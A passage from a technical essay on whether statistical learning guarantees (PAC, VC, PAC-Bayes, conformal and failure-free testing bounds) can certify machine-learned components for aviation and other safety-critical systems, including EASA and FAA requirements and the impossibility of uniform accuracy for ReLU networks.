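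An operator would want conditional coverage, a 95 percent chance of being right at each particular x. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that when inputs are continuous, any method that provides this for every distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. No earlier example falls exactly on x, and the user cannot infer what happens at x from nearby examples without assuming some smoothness.

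Barber and colleagues asked whether a method can meet a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least a share s of all inputs. A crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary method with an overall failure rate of at most 0.05 × s, because a group with share s that fails more than 5 percent of the time would alone push the overall rate above that limit. Their main theorem shows that this is essentially the best any method can do in expected interval length. To protect every group as small as the leaks, the overall coverage has to rise to 99.995 percent. For surrogate Q, this widens the interval to ±10 bar on every input, including the 99.9 percent on which Q is exact. With fewer than 19,999 examples in the second part, the intervals are infinite.

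Engineers who can name the leak condition in advance can calibrate it separately and keep narrow intervals for normal operation. Barber and colleagues extend this to larger collections of groups, such as all balls around a point in the input space. If the collection's VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples that fall in a group of share s, their method gives intervals close to the best of their form. If the collection is so rich that it can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 inputs, where n is the number of examples, only the crude solution remains. Conformal prediction needs no hypothesis class for the model, but protection for particular conditions again depends on a restricted list drawn up in advance.

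Later work has not removed the obstacle. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median output at a given input. It also mentions separate research on training-conditional coverage, which is the coverage achieved with the data the developers actually drew. Such a guarantee has a δ as well as an α because it must allow for an unlucky draw.

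### Probabilistic bounds on rounding error

Numerical analysts also prove bounds that hold with high probability, but their bounds are on the error that accumulates during a computation. *Stochastic formal correctness of numerical algorithms*, a NASA symposium paper by Daumas, Lester and colleagues, considers a program that adds numbers between −2 and 2 a thousand times a second. In ten hours of flight it performs about 2²⁵ additions. If each number carries an error of up to 2⁻²⁴, the worst-case total error is 2, as large as the largest number being added. The worst case requires nearly all the errors to have the same sign, which is extremely unlikely if they are unrelated.

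Daumas and colleagues therefore treat each error as an independent random quantity that is symmetric about zero. By Lévy's inequality, the probability that the accumulated error ever exceeds a limit during the run is at most twice the probability that it exceeds the limit at the end. They then bound the probability at the end with Markov's inequality, which for a total error S and any even power 2k gives

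Pr[ |S| ≥ t ] ≤ (expected value of S²ᵏ) / t²ᵏ.

If a computation runs for a billion steps, with two errors of up to 2⁻²⁴ in each, the accumulated error S can reach about 119 in the worst case. If we allow a failure probability of one in a billion, the bound based on the square of S is 69, which is little better. The bound based on the 44th power of S is about 0.01.

A probabilistic bound on rounding and measurement errors could not replace a PAC guarantee, even at one in a billion, the figure also used in the aviation rules. It assumes that the program uses the right formula and treats only those errors as random, so it needs no distribution of inputs. Applied to a surrogate, it would limit the difference between the computed output and the function that the weights define, but it would not show whether that function resembles the simulation.

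It also relies on the weak premise that rounding errors are random, although ordinary rounding is deterministic. A program that repeatedly adds the same number may round in the same direction for long stretches, and the total error can then approach the worst case. Daumas and colleagues advise caution in using their limits wherever the errors may not be independent.

### Learning theory and the problem of induction

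PAC theory also depends on assumptions, and philosophers have argued about whether, given those assumptions, it can contribute anything to the problem of induction. David Hume raised this problem in 1739 when he asked what grounds we have for beliefs about things we have not observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot supply the grounds, because nature could change its course without contradiction. An appeal to past experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what needs to be justified.

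Gilbert Harman introduced PAC learning to philosophers, according to the same encyclopedia's entry on *Formal Learning Theory*. In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), Harman and Kulkarni treat the problem of induction as partly about reliability, and they measure a method's reliability by its statistically expected percentage of errors. Learning theory proves bounds on that percentage, so they take the theory to be an account of when induction is reliable. Their *Precis* of the book contrasts this with the view that we justify our methods by adjusting them and our beliefs to each other until they fit. They agree that people reason this way, but say there is considerable evidence that the results are fragile and unreliable.

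In *Comments on "Reliable Reasoning"*, Glenn Shafer objected that learning theory makes "a very special assumption", that all observations come from the same probability distribution. Sterkenburg agrees that the i.i.d. assumption functions as a version of the uniformity of nature, so it faces Hume's question of what justifies it. Even if we grant the assumption, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a method that succeeds on every target. The theory can therefore offer reliability only relative to an assumed source and an assumed hypothesis class. Sterkenburg defends it on the grounds that nobody begins an inquiry without beliefs, and that it is worth knowing how to proceed well from the ones we have. This seems right, but a certifier still has to examine the starting beliefs separately, because a PAC guarantee does not justify them.

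*Probably Approximately Correct* (Valiant, 2013) states two assumptions about learning. The first is that we apply a generalisation in a situation not fundamentally different from the one in which we learned it. The second is that the world contains regularities that a feasible amount of computation can detect. Either can hold without the other. A cipher with a fixed key never changes, yet no feasible method is known to learn it. A pump may follow a simple law that a small model learns easily, but that law may change when a technician replaces the impeller. Hume's objection to induction applies to both assumptions, since past success proves neither. Valiant's reply is in effect that where both hold, learning needs no further explanation. Engineers can check the second more easily, because a held-out test shows whether a method has found a regularity in the data, but the test can't show whether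 the pump will still follow that regularity next year.

### Whether the theory favours simple hypotheses

The bounds cannot choose the hypothesis class, but they might still support a general preference for simple models, which engineers often appeal to when they have little else to go on. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) restates a 1987 theorem by Blumer and colleagues that seemed to support this preference. An Occam algorithm receives m examples of a target whose shortest description has ℓ symbols. It returns, in polynomial time, a function that fits all the examples and whose description has at most ℓᶜ·mᵅ symbols, for constants c ≥ 1 and α < 1. (This α is unrelated to the failure rate in conformal prediction.) With binary symbols, there are only about 2 to the power ℓᶜ·mᵅ such functions. The exponent grows more slowly than m, so the union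 bound eventually rules out every bad one. Any class that has an Occam algorithm is therefore PAC learnable in polynomial time. Blumer and colleagues presented this result as support for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

Daniel Herrmann argued against this interpretation in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). The proof depends on the number of candidate functions, not their simplicity, so Herrmann was able to prove a parallel theorem for an algorithm that restricts itself to an equally small set of the most complex functions. If the first theorem justified a preference for simplicity, the second would justify a preference for complexity, so neither does. Herrmann argues that the guarantee depends instead on the set being small and containing something approximately correct, which is an unstated assumption about the problem.

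Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the twin is not well defined in general, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long and so there may be no "most complex" functions to choose. They also deny that an Occam algorithm needs the unstated assumption. Its length limit is never below ℓ, so the target is always among the candidates, whereas someone who picks a small set of complex functions needs prior knowledge to be sure of including it. This advantage is real but practical, because a search that starts with short descriptions and gradually allows longer ones must eventually reach the target. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

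A version of Herrmann's point holds despite the technical objection. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* considers only the rules whose serial numbers are primes up to n, the number of examples. When n is large, most of these rules are very long programs, but the usual bound applies because there are few of them. For n = 1,000 there are 168 such rules, and the chance that any of them with an error rate of 1 percent or more fits all the examples is below 1 percent. Program length also depends on the language. A function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another, and no theorem determines which language is right.

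Sterkenburg tries to defend a more modest simplicity principle, which applies to the hypothesis class and measures simplicity by VC dimension, a quantity that does not depend on how the functions are described. He argues that if we want a guarantee of learnability and have prior knowledge to express as a class, we should choose the simplest class that knowledge allows, because a lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had objected in 1999 that the theory gives no basis for choosing among small classes, and that a small class is useful only if it happens to contain a good function. Sterkenburg accepts this. Without prior knowledge, the principle would lead us to choose a class with a single function, which leaves nothing to learn.

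The philosopher John Norton's work suggests a more serious objection, that a preference for simplicity helps only where the facts are already simple, which would make the argument circular. In the sequel, Sterkenburg answers with structural risk minimisation, a method of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that searches a sequence of function classes and adds to the sample error a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the class. Take 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If a good function lies in the 25th, the error term in the bound is about 44 percent smaller than for an unpenalised search of the largest class. If the only good functions lie in the largest class, the term is about 2 percent larger. Because the possible gain far exceeds the possible loss, the preference makes sense even for someone with no opinion on whether the world is simple.

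That reply is persuasive about the choice between the two searches, but it depends on having classes whose bounds are small enough to be informative. Sterkenburg concedes that prior knowledge is often too weak to supply such a class. Designers of deep networks in particular tend to settle on large, general-purpose architectures by trial and error.

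## How large the guaranteed error is for neural networks and rare failures

A large, general-purpose architecture means a large hypothesis class, and the size of the class largely determines how much error a PAC guarantee allows. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, prints one form of the VC bound in its guidance for companies that want to use machine learning in aviation. For a class of VC dimension d and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

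gap < √((d·ln(2m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where the gap is the difference between the error on the training sample and the average error.

### The VC bound in numbers

Each of the neural networks that researchers built for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has about 13,000 weights in seven layers. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2019 that the VC dimension of such networks grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. For one of these small networks, d = 100,000 is therefore a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude. With δ = 0.001, EASA's formula gives:

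| Training examples | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.55 |
| 10 million | 0.23 |
| 100 million | 0.087 |
| 1 billion | 0.031 |
| 12.4 billion | 0.010 |

A network that made no mistakes on a million training examples could be wrong on half of all inputs without violating the bound. Reducing δ to one in a billion would change the 0.55 by only about 0.00001, so nearly all of the gap comes from d.

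The printed formula also understates the error bound. Vapnik's version has d·(ln(2m/d) + 1) in place of d·ln(2m/d), which raises the bound from 0.55 to 0.63. When d equals m, Vapnik's version gives 1.30, an error rate of at most 130 percent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it is true of any model. Image-recognition networks often have tens of millions of weights and about a million training images, so their d is far larger than m. Once d exceeds 2m, the logarithm in EASA's version becomes negative and the formula is meaningless.

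VC bounds must hold for even the worst distribution, so they can overstate how much data is needed. In the earlier example of intervals, they overstated it by a factor of about ten. Reducing the requirement here by the same factor would still leave more than a billion examples.

### Why theorists came to doubt such bounds

Theorists had long hoped that a finer measure of complexity would produce small bounds for realistic networks. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made this look unlikely with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave random labels to all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Standard networks learned the random labels perfectly and then did no better than chance on new images. With the correct labels, a network of the same design also fitted the training images perfectly,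 but classified more than 85 percent of new images correctly.

Training on random labels and training on correct labels involve the same hypothesis class, sample size and sample error, so a bound that depends only on those three must give the same number for both. Since the bound has to hold for the random labels, where the average error is 90 percent, it is too high to be useful for the correct ones. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity have the same problem. If a class can fit every labelling of the sample, Rₘ is one half, and the term 2Rₘ in the bound is already 100 percent.

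One possible way to lower the guaranteed error was to count only the functions that training produces, which might be a small part of the class. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter ruled out much of this approach in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). In one experiment, they trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. The trained network was right on nearly all new points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point across to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these moved points, even though they were a typical sample from the same distribution.

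This rules out any proof by uniform convergence, which needs the sample errors of all the functions in the class to be close to their average errors on almost every sample. The trained network has an average error near zero but an error near 100 percent on the altered sample. Such a network and altered sample exist for almost every training set, so the guaranteed gap has to be close to 1 even if the class contains only functions that training produces. The networks in both papers predicted well when they had real structure to learn, but the standard method could not prove that they would.

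### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The bounds that later became useful give up on treating all functions alike. In the union bound for a finite class, every function gets an equal share of the failure probability δ. Developers can instead divide δ unequally, as long as they do so before seeing the data. If a function h gets the share P(h)·δ, and the shares P(h) add up to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

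average error ≤ sample error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The list of weights P is called a prior, but the bound holds even if nobody believes it. A bad choice only makes the bound large. Equal weights give back the term ln|H|. A natural alternative is to give high weight to functions with short descriptions. A function that takes b bits to write down then gets P(h) = 2⁻ᵇ, and the term becomes b·ln 2. The network with 10,000 eight-bit weights takes 80,000 bits, so with a million examples its guaranteed gap is about 0.17. If the developers can find an equally good network that compresses to 1,000 bits, the gap falls to 0.019.

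A PAC-Bayes bound extends this from single functions to a probability distribution Q over functions. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard form, in which the cost ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q has moved from the prior:

mean average error under Q ≤ mean sample error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

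This helps with neural networks because many of their weights can shift a little without making the network perform worse. Q can then spread over the nearby settings. A wide Q is closer to the prior than a narrow one, so KL is smaller.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this idea in 2017 to compute the first non-vacuous bound for a modern type of network with many more weights than training examples. The task was to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They trained a network in the ordinary way, put a bell curve around each weight, and then adjusted the centres and widths to minimise the bound. For one network with about 470,000 weights and 55,000 training examples, the bound was about 16 percent and the measured error about 3 percent. On random labels, the same procedure correctly gave a vacuous bound, above 100 percent.

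The guarantee covers a network that draws its weights afresh from Q for every prediction. Such a network would be poorly suited to an aircraft, since the same input could get two different answers. Compression bounds avoid the randomness but apply to the compressed network rather than the original. Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) guaranteed an error of at most 96.5 percent on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 categories. Guessing is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, so the bound is non-vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a 2024 bound for the language model Llama 2 likewise holds for a version with its weights reduced to two bits each, and may not hold for the original.

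Recent values for language models vary a great deal with what the bound has to cover. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds how well two models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is in bits, and lower is better:

| Model | Loss on the sample | Guaranteed loss | Loss from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
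| Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

A model choosing uniformly at random among about 29,000 tokens would have a loss of 14.84 bits, and one choosing among about 165 would have a loss of 7.37 bits. These bounds used 200,000 calibration examples. With only 32,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous again.

Bounds can be much tighter when training changes the model only a little. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) further trained language models with billions of weights on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The base model was fixed beforehand, so only the update counts towards the bound. They first let a large model learn the task freely, then trained a student model whose update depends on very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to a few levels. Their theorem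 allows any search procedure, because the bound depends only on the result. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy.

With 10,000 training problems, δ = 0.05 and many sampled answers per problem, the formula gives a gap of about 6 percentage points for an update compressed to 100 bits, but more than 2,000 percentage points for an update with a million 16-bit numbers. The compressed models lost some performance, keeping 84 to 97 percent of what standard fine-tuning achieved. The theorem also requires the training problems to be independent of the base model, which fails if the base model's original training text contained them.

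The choice of prior matters just as much when developers keep the model's weights fixed and search only for a good prompt, the text that instructs the model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that there are so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous when examples are few. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prior that gives every 20-token prompt the same probability P makes ln(1/P) about 216, so the gap is 0.74 with 200 examples and δ = 0.05. A prior that gave the chosen prompt a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ would reduce the gap to 0.28.

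Bazinet and colleagues certify a network, f, without changing it, by comparing it with a simpler model, h, that has a good error bound. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. The error rate of f is therefore at most the error rate of h plus the rate of disagreement, which developers can measure without knowing the correct answers. If h has a guaranteed error of 5 percent and the two models disagree on 2 percent of 10,000 fresh inputs, then f has an error of at most about 9 percent, after an allowance for chance. This method could suit a surrogate for a simulation that takes hours per run, because developers would not have to run the simulation on the extra inputs. It works only if a simple model can imitate the network closely. Bazinet and colleagues class the competing bounds for unmodified networks, including those based on dividing up the input space, as vacuous.

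Some error bounds for neural networks are now non-vacuous, but they are in whole percentage points, while the aviation limits range from one in a thousand per hour down to one in a billion.

### Testing with no failures

Compression can't close that gap. If an update compressed to nothing at all, the term with ln(1/δ) would remain, and the developers would in effect be testing a single fixed function. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about a model that they evaluate on an independent sample, where the complexity penalty drops out of their bound. A held-out test is therefore the best case. With only one function in the class, the term ln|H| disappears from the earlier sample size for finite classes, and a test without failures supports an error rate of at most ε as soon as

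m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

At 95 percent confidence ln(1/δ) is about 3, which gives the following for the FAA's categories if one trial is one hour of operation:

| Severity | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

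A single failure during the test raises the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, even if the engineers decide the failure was a fluke. A thousand units running in parallel would need more than three centuries to finish the test.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about conventional software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered two ways to avoid such long tests. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, but this cannot establish very low failure rates without similarly long tests. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. However, experiments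 had already shown that independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Showing that a particular pair does not would require measuring how often they fail together, which takes as many hours as the original test.

The objection applies at least as strongly to learned components, because networks trained on the same sample all lack training data in the same regions, as programmer B's ten sine networks did beyond 4π.

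Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 from a Bayesian starting point, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for some time without failing, and assessors had no firm opinion about its reliability beforehand, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is only about one half. With a uniform prior on the failure rate and m clean trials, the chance is exactly (m + 1)/(2m + 1). To conclude from a thousand hours of testing that a system will last a million hours on average, an assessor must have more or less believed it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini did not think that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, could be quantified well enough to make up for the limited testing.

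Surrogates are a partial exception, because their developers can test them against the original simulation. EASA's guidance allows a surrogate's test data to come entirely from a high-fidelity model. If one run of the simulation takes a minute, 3 billion runs take about 5,700 years of processor time, or seven months on 10,000 processors. If a run takes a millisecond, one processor can finish in five weeks. Per-answer targets are stricter than per-hour ones, but when the simulation is fast, the number of trials is no longer the main obstacle.

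A harder problem is that the formula assumes the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution the surrogate will meet in use. If the test generator omits a condition that occurs once in 100 million hours, the surrogate could fail every time that condition occurs, at ten times the permitted catastrophic rate, and no number of trials would detect it. Engineers would have to know the frequencies of rare conditions to within about one part in a billion, which they could learn only from the long operating experience that the computer test was supposed to replace.

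### Using a test set more than once

The formula also assumes that developers chose the model without looking at the test set. Suppose a model that errs on 1 percent of inputs makes seven mistakes on the earlier test of 690 examples. If the developers correct the model on those seven inputs and run the same test again, it is certain to pass, though its error rate on all other inputs is still 1 percent. EASA warns that this kind of iteration may invalidate the test set and force the applicant to create a new one.

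Less blatant reuse of a test set also weakens the guarantee. If developers measure k finished models on one test set, then by the union bound the probability that at least one result is misleading is at most k·δ. Earlier, 38,000 examples were enough to measure one error rate to within a percentage point with δ = 0.001. With a thousand models on the same examples, k·δ is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To restore the guarantee, the developers need about 73,000 examples, less than twice as many, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of k.

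That calculation requires all thousand models to exist before the first test, but developers usually look at a result, change the model and test again. Even if each test returns only "better" or "worse", a thousand rounds can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of results. The union bound has to cover a model for each sequence, which raises the requirement to about 3.5 million examples. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that adding a little random noise to the reported scores lets developers reuse a test set for many more rounds, because the required sample size then grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

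Experience suggests that the worst case is rare for popular benchmarks. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after researchers had reused the old ones for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models that did best on the old images generally still did best on the new ones. They attributed the drop mainly to small differences in how the new images were collected. The stable rankings are reassuring, but a certifier needs the error rate itself, and a drop of several points would far exceed any of the aviation limits.

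### Error bounds in a safety argument

Bounds on error probability can still be useful. Hermann Kaindl and Stefan Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, argue that safety engineers set a tolerable rate for each hazard and add up the contributions of the parts, and have never promised the absence of harm. Learned components will always make some errors, and the internal structure of a deep network is very hard to verify. Kaindl and Kramer propose using a bound on a component's error probability in the hazard calculation, just as engineers use a failure rate for a valve.

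If a plant's cooling pipes leak ten times a year and the operator tolerates one undetected leak in 10,000 years, at most one leak in 100,000 may go unnoticed. If a mechanical pressure switch misses one leak in a hundred, the learned detector may miss one in a thousand. Testing the detector on 3,000 independent examples of leaks without a miss would support this rate at 95 percent confidence. Because each trial is a leak rather than an arbitrary moment of operation, long periods of normal running cannot hide a detector that misses leaks.

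*Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Osbert Bastani, 2021) builds the same kind of reasoning into programming tools. The programmer writes a program with gaps, for example "report a person if the network's score is at least c", and states a requirement such as finding 95 percent of the people. The tool uses held-out examples to choose c so that the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Because it adjusts only a few numbers such as c, the hypothesis class and the bounds are small even if the network inside the program is large.

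Both proposals are sound for moderate targets. The plant calculation depends on the switch and the detector failing on different leaks, and Butler and Finelli's objection applies to that assumption. A slow leak, for example, might be hard for both to detect. Engineers can sometimes use physics to justify assuming independent failures, since a spring and a neural network have little in common, but that justification comes from knowledge of the plant, not from the theorem.

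### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA has gone further than most regulators by requiring applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", under objective LM-04 of its Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024). In its compliance guidance, EASA explains the VC bound and acknowledges that for large models the values "are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It does not rule out sharper bounds in the future. In the meantime, applicants may compute a bound from a test set. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity, but it requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

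A further objective, LM-14, is for applicants to verify the bound with the test set. This checks a bound derived from training data, but it adds nothing if the applicant calculated the bound from the test set, unless there is a second test set.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find out how applicants could meet objectives like these. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis completed it in May 2024, using ACAS Xu as one of three test cases. They reviewed the existing methods for bounding a model's error on unseen data and analysed their limitations. The *MLEAP* executive summary, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, lists misunderstanding of the bounds among the significant pitfalls in industrial practice. Some complexity measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who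 selects the network with the better bound may get one that generalises worse.

Applicants typically comply with LM-04 by combining extensive testing on varied data with theoretical analysis, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. The paper also reports that EASA will at first accept learned components only below the two strictest design assurance levels, A and B, which broadly correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. EASA's reasons are limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. A joint industry standard, ED-324, is to cover only levels C and D in its first release. The levels below A and B are also the ones for which the table of failure-free hours still gives achievable numbers.

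The FAA has no equivalent of LM-04. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it prefers evidence about the finished model to evidence about the development process, and the characteristics it requires include the expected error and a statistical level of confidence in the output. In the FAA's first trial case, Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network as a surrogate for a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance at level D, where the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation.

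European rules for AI in aviation are not yet final. EASA describes NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is to apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

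In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. This draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a person may be absent during the operation, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Because those actions affect the system's later inputs, its training examples are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the formula that accompanied LM-04 does not apply as it stands. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verify that a model generalises at an appropriate level of performance, but it mentions no numerical bound.

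Besides LM-04, EASA has objectives that require a learned component to remain stable and robust throughout its operational design domain (the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work), including corner cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet these requirements together, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over the entire input space, which may be very large. This objection would apply even if the guaranteed average error were tiny.

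## Why a small average error does not bound the error at each input

A learned component can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong on rare inputs, as surrogate Q was during leaks in the cooling pipe. Mathematicians measure the size of an error over a whole domain with a norm, and three norms matter here:

- the L¹ norm is the mean of |h(x) − f(x)|;
- the L² norm is the square root of the mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight;
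- the uniform norm is the largest error anywhere in the domain, so it equals the uniform error.

Surrogate P is always wrong by the same amount, so all three of its norms are 0.01 bar. For surrogate Q, they are 0.01, 0.32 and 10 bar. If the uniform norm is small, the other two must be small as well, but the reverse does not hold. A mean error of A only limits how common large errors are, because at most a fraction A/t of inputs can have an error of t or more.

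A program that calls a numerical routine usually needs a uniform bound, which limits the error at every input, because the program calculates the inputs itself and they may follow a very different distribution from the training sample. Suppose an optimiser searches for the lightest beam that can carry a load, using a surrogate to predict the stress. If the surrogate badly underestimates the stress for one design in a million, the search may well end at that design, because it looks light and safe.

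### A small average with a large maximum

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, trained a 22-layer network to approximate log(sin 50x + 2) + sin 5x on an interval of length 1, using the function's exact values at 1,000 random points. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as large.

The function is not especially difficult to approximate. If we join neighbouring samples with straight lines, the error between two samples is at most the largest second derivative times the square of the gap, divided by 8. The second derivative here never exceeds 2,525, and the widest gap among 1,000 random points is typically about 0.0075. The error would therefore typically stay below 0.02, a tenth of the network's maximum error.

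*The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (Adcock and Dexter, 2020) reports narrow spikes in trained networks. One network with 20 hidden layers of 200 neurons fitted noiseless data from a one-variable function with a mean squared loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷, yet had a spike near x = 0.2334. A network with 800 neurons per layer had several spikes.

### How many samples uniform accuracy requires

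Better training might remove such spikes, so Berner and colleagues asked what the best possible learner could achieve. They made the task easy. The target is a neural network that uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The learner knows the network's architecture, can choose which inputs to sample, receives exact outputs and has unlimited computing time.

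Suppose the networks have d inputs, k layers of up to 3d neurons, and weights between −c and c. Berner and colleagues proved that a learner which guarantees a uniform error of at most ε for every such target needs at least

m ≥ ( cᵏ·(3d)ᵏ⁻¹ / (1,536·d·ε) )ᵈ

samples. The requirement grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. For d = 15, k = 7, c = 2 and ε = 1/1024, it comes to about 10¹⁶⁰, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The network in question has only about 11,000 weights. For a small L² error, by contrast, the number of samples has to grow only polynomially with d. Even the agnostic PAC bound for the earlier network with 10,000 eight-bit weights was only 1.1 billion.

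### The bump between the samples

The proof hides a narrow bump where the learner has not looked:

1. A small network can compute a bump. For one input x, the expression ½·ReLU(x − y + w) − ReLU(x − y) is zero up to y − w, rises to w/2 at y, and then falls, becoming negative beyond y + w. The network adds up one such expression for each of the d inputs, subtracts (d − 1)·w/2 and applies ReLU again. The result is positive only if every input lies within w of the bump's centre, and exactly zero elsewhere. The remaining layers make the bump taller. In the example, a layer of 45 neurons with weights of 2 multiplies the height by 90, and the finished bump can be about 12 billion times as high as its half-width w.
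2. Some region contains no samples. If we divide the domain into more than m equal boxes, at least one box is empty, and a sufficiently narrow bump fits inside it. With 15 inputs, cutting each axis into thirds produces over 14 million boxes, so a million samples leave at least 13 million of them empty.
3. The learner cannot detect the bump. A network with a bump in an empty box outputs zero at every sample, and so does a network with the same bump upside down. The learner sees identical data in both cases and must return the same function. At the centre, the two targets differ by twice the bump's height, so the learner's function is wrong by at least the full height for one of them.

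More samples eventually help because they confine the bump to a smaller box, where the limit on the weights makes it lower. But halving the width of the boxes multiplies their number by 2ᵈ, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. The average error is much easier to control because a bump in one small box hardly affects it.

Adaptive sampling, in which the learner chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs, does not avoid the problem. As long as every output is zero, the learner chooses the same inputs as it would for the zero function. We can therefore run it on the zero function, note which m inputs it picks, and put the bump in a box that it missed. Choosing inputs at random does not help much either, because with enough boxes, any given set of m samples misses most of the possible bumps.

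Sampling derivatives does not help, because the bump is flat outside its box. The theorem therefore also covers physics-informed training, which checks at sampled points whether a network satisfies a differential equation. Minimising the largest error on the sample instead of the mean would not help either, because the bump does not change any sampled value.

Berner and colleagues also found an upper bound on the number of samples, using a simple method that divides the domain into boxes, samples the centre of each and returns that value throughout the box. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/ε at the same rate as the lower bound. Knowing that the target is a small network therefore does little to help achieve uniform accuracy, beyond limiting how steep the target can be.

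The size of the lower bound depends heavily on how steep the networks may be. If we require the squared weights in each layer to sum to at most 4, instead of limiting each weight to 2, the slope of the example network cannot exceed 128, and the lower bound falls from 10¹⁶⁰ to about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples. If we also relax ε from 1/1024 to 0.01, it falls to about five samples and is no longer informative. The number of samples actually needed may be higher, since the bounds are not tight for large d. Still, the lower bound is astronomically large only when the class allows extremely steep functions or the required accuracy is very fine.

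### What 8,640 training runs showed

To test whether ordinary training has the same problem, Berner and colleagues generated 80 "teacher" networks with random weights, 40 with one input and 40 with three. They trained "student" networks to imitate each teacher from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples, using three network widths, three batch sizes (the number of examples per training step) and three random seeds, for 8,640 runs in all. They estimated each error from about 17 million new points and, for each sample size, reported the error for the worst teacher under the best training settings.

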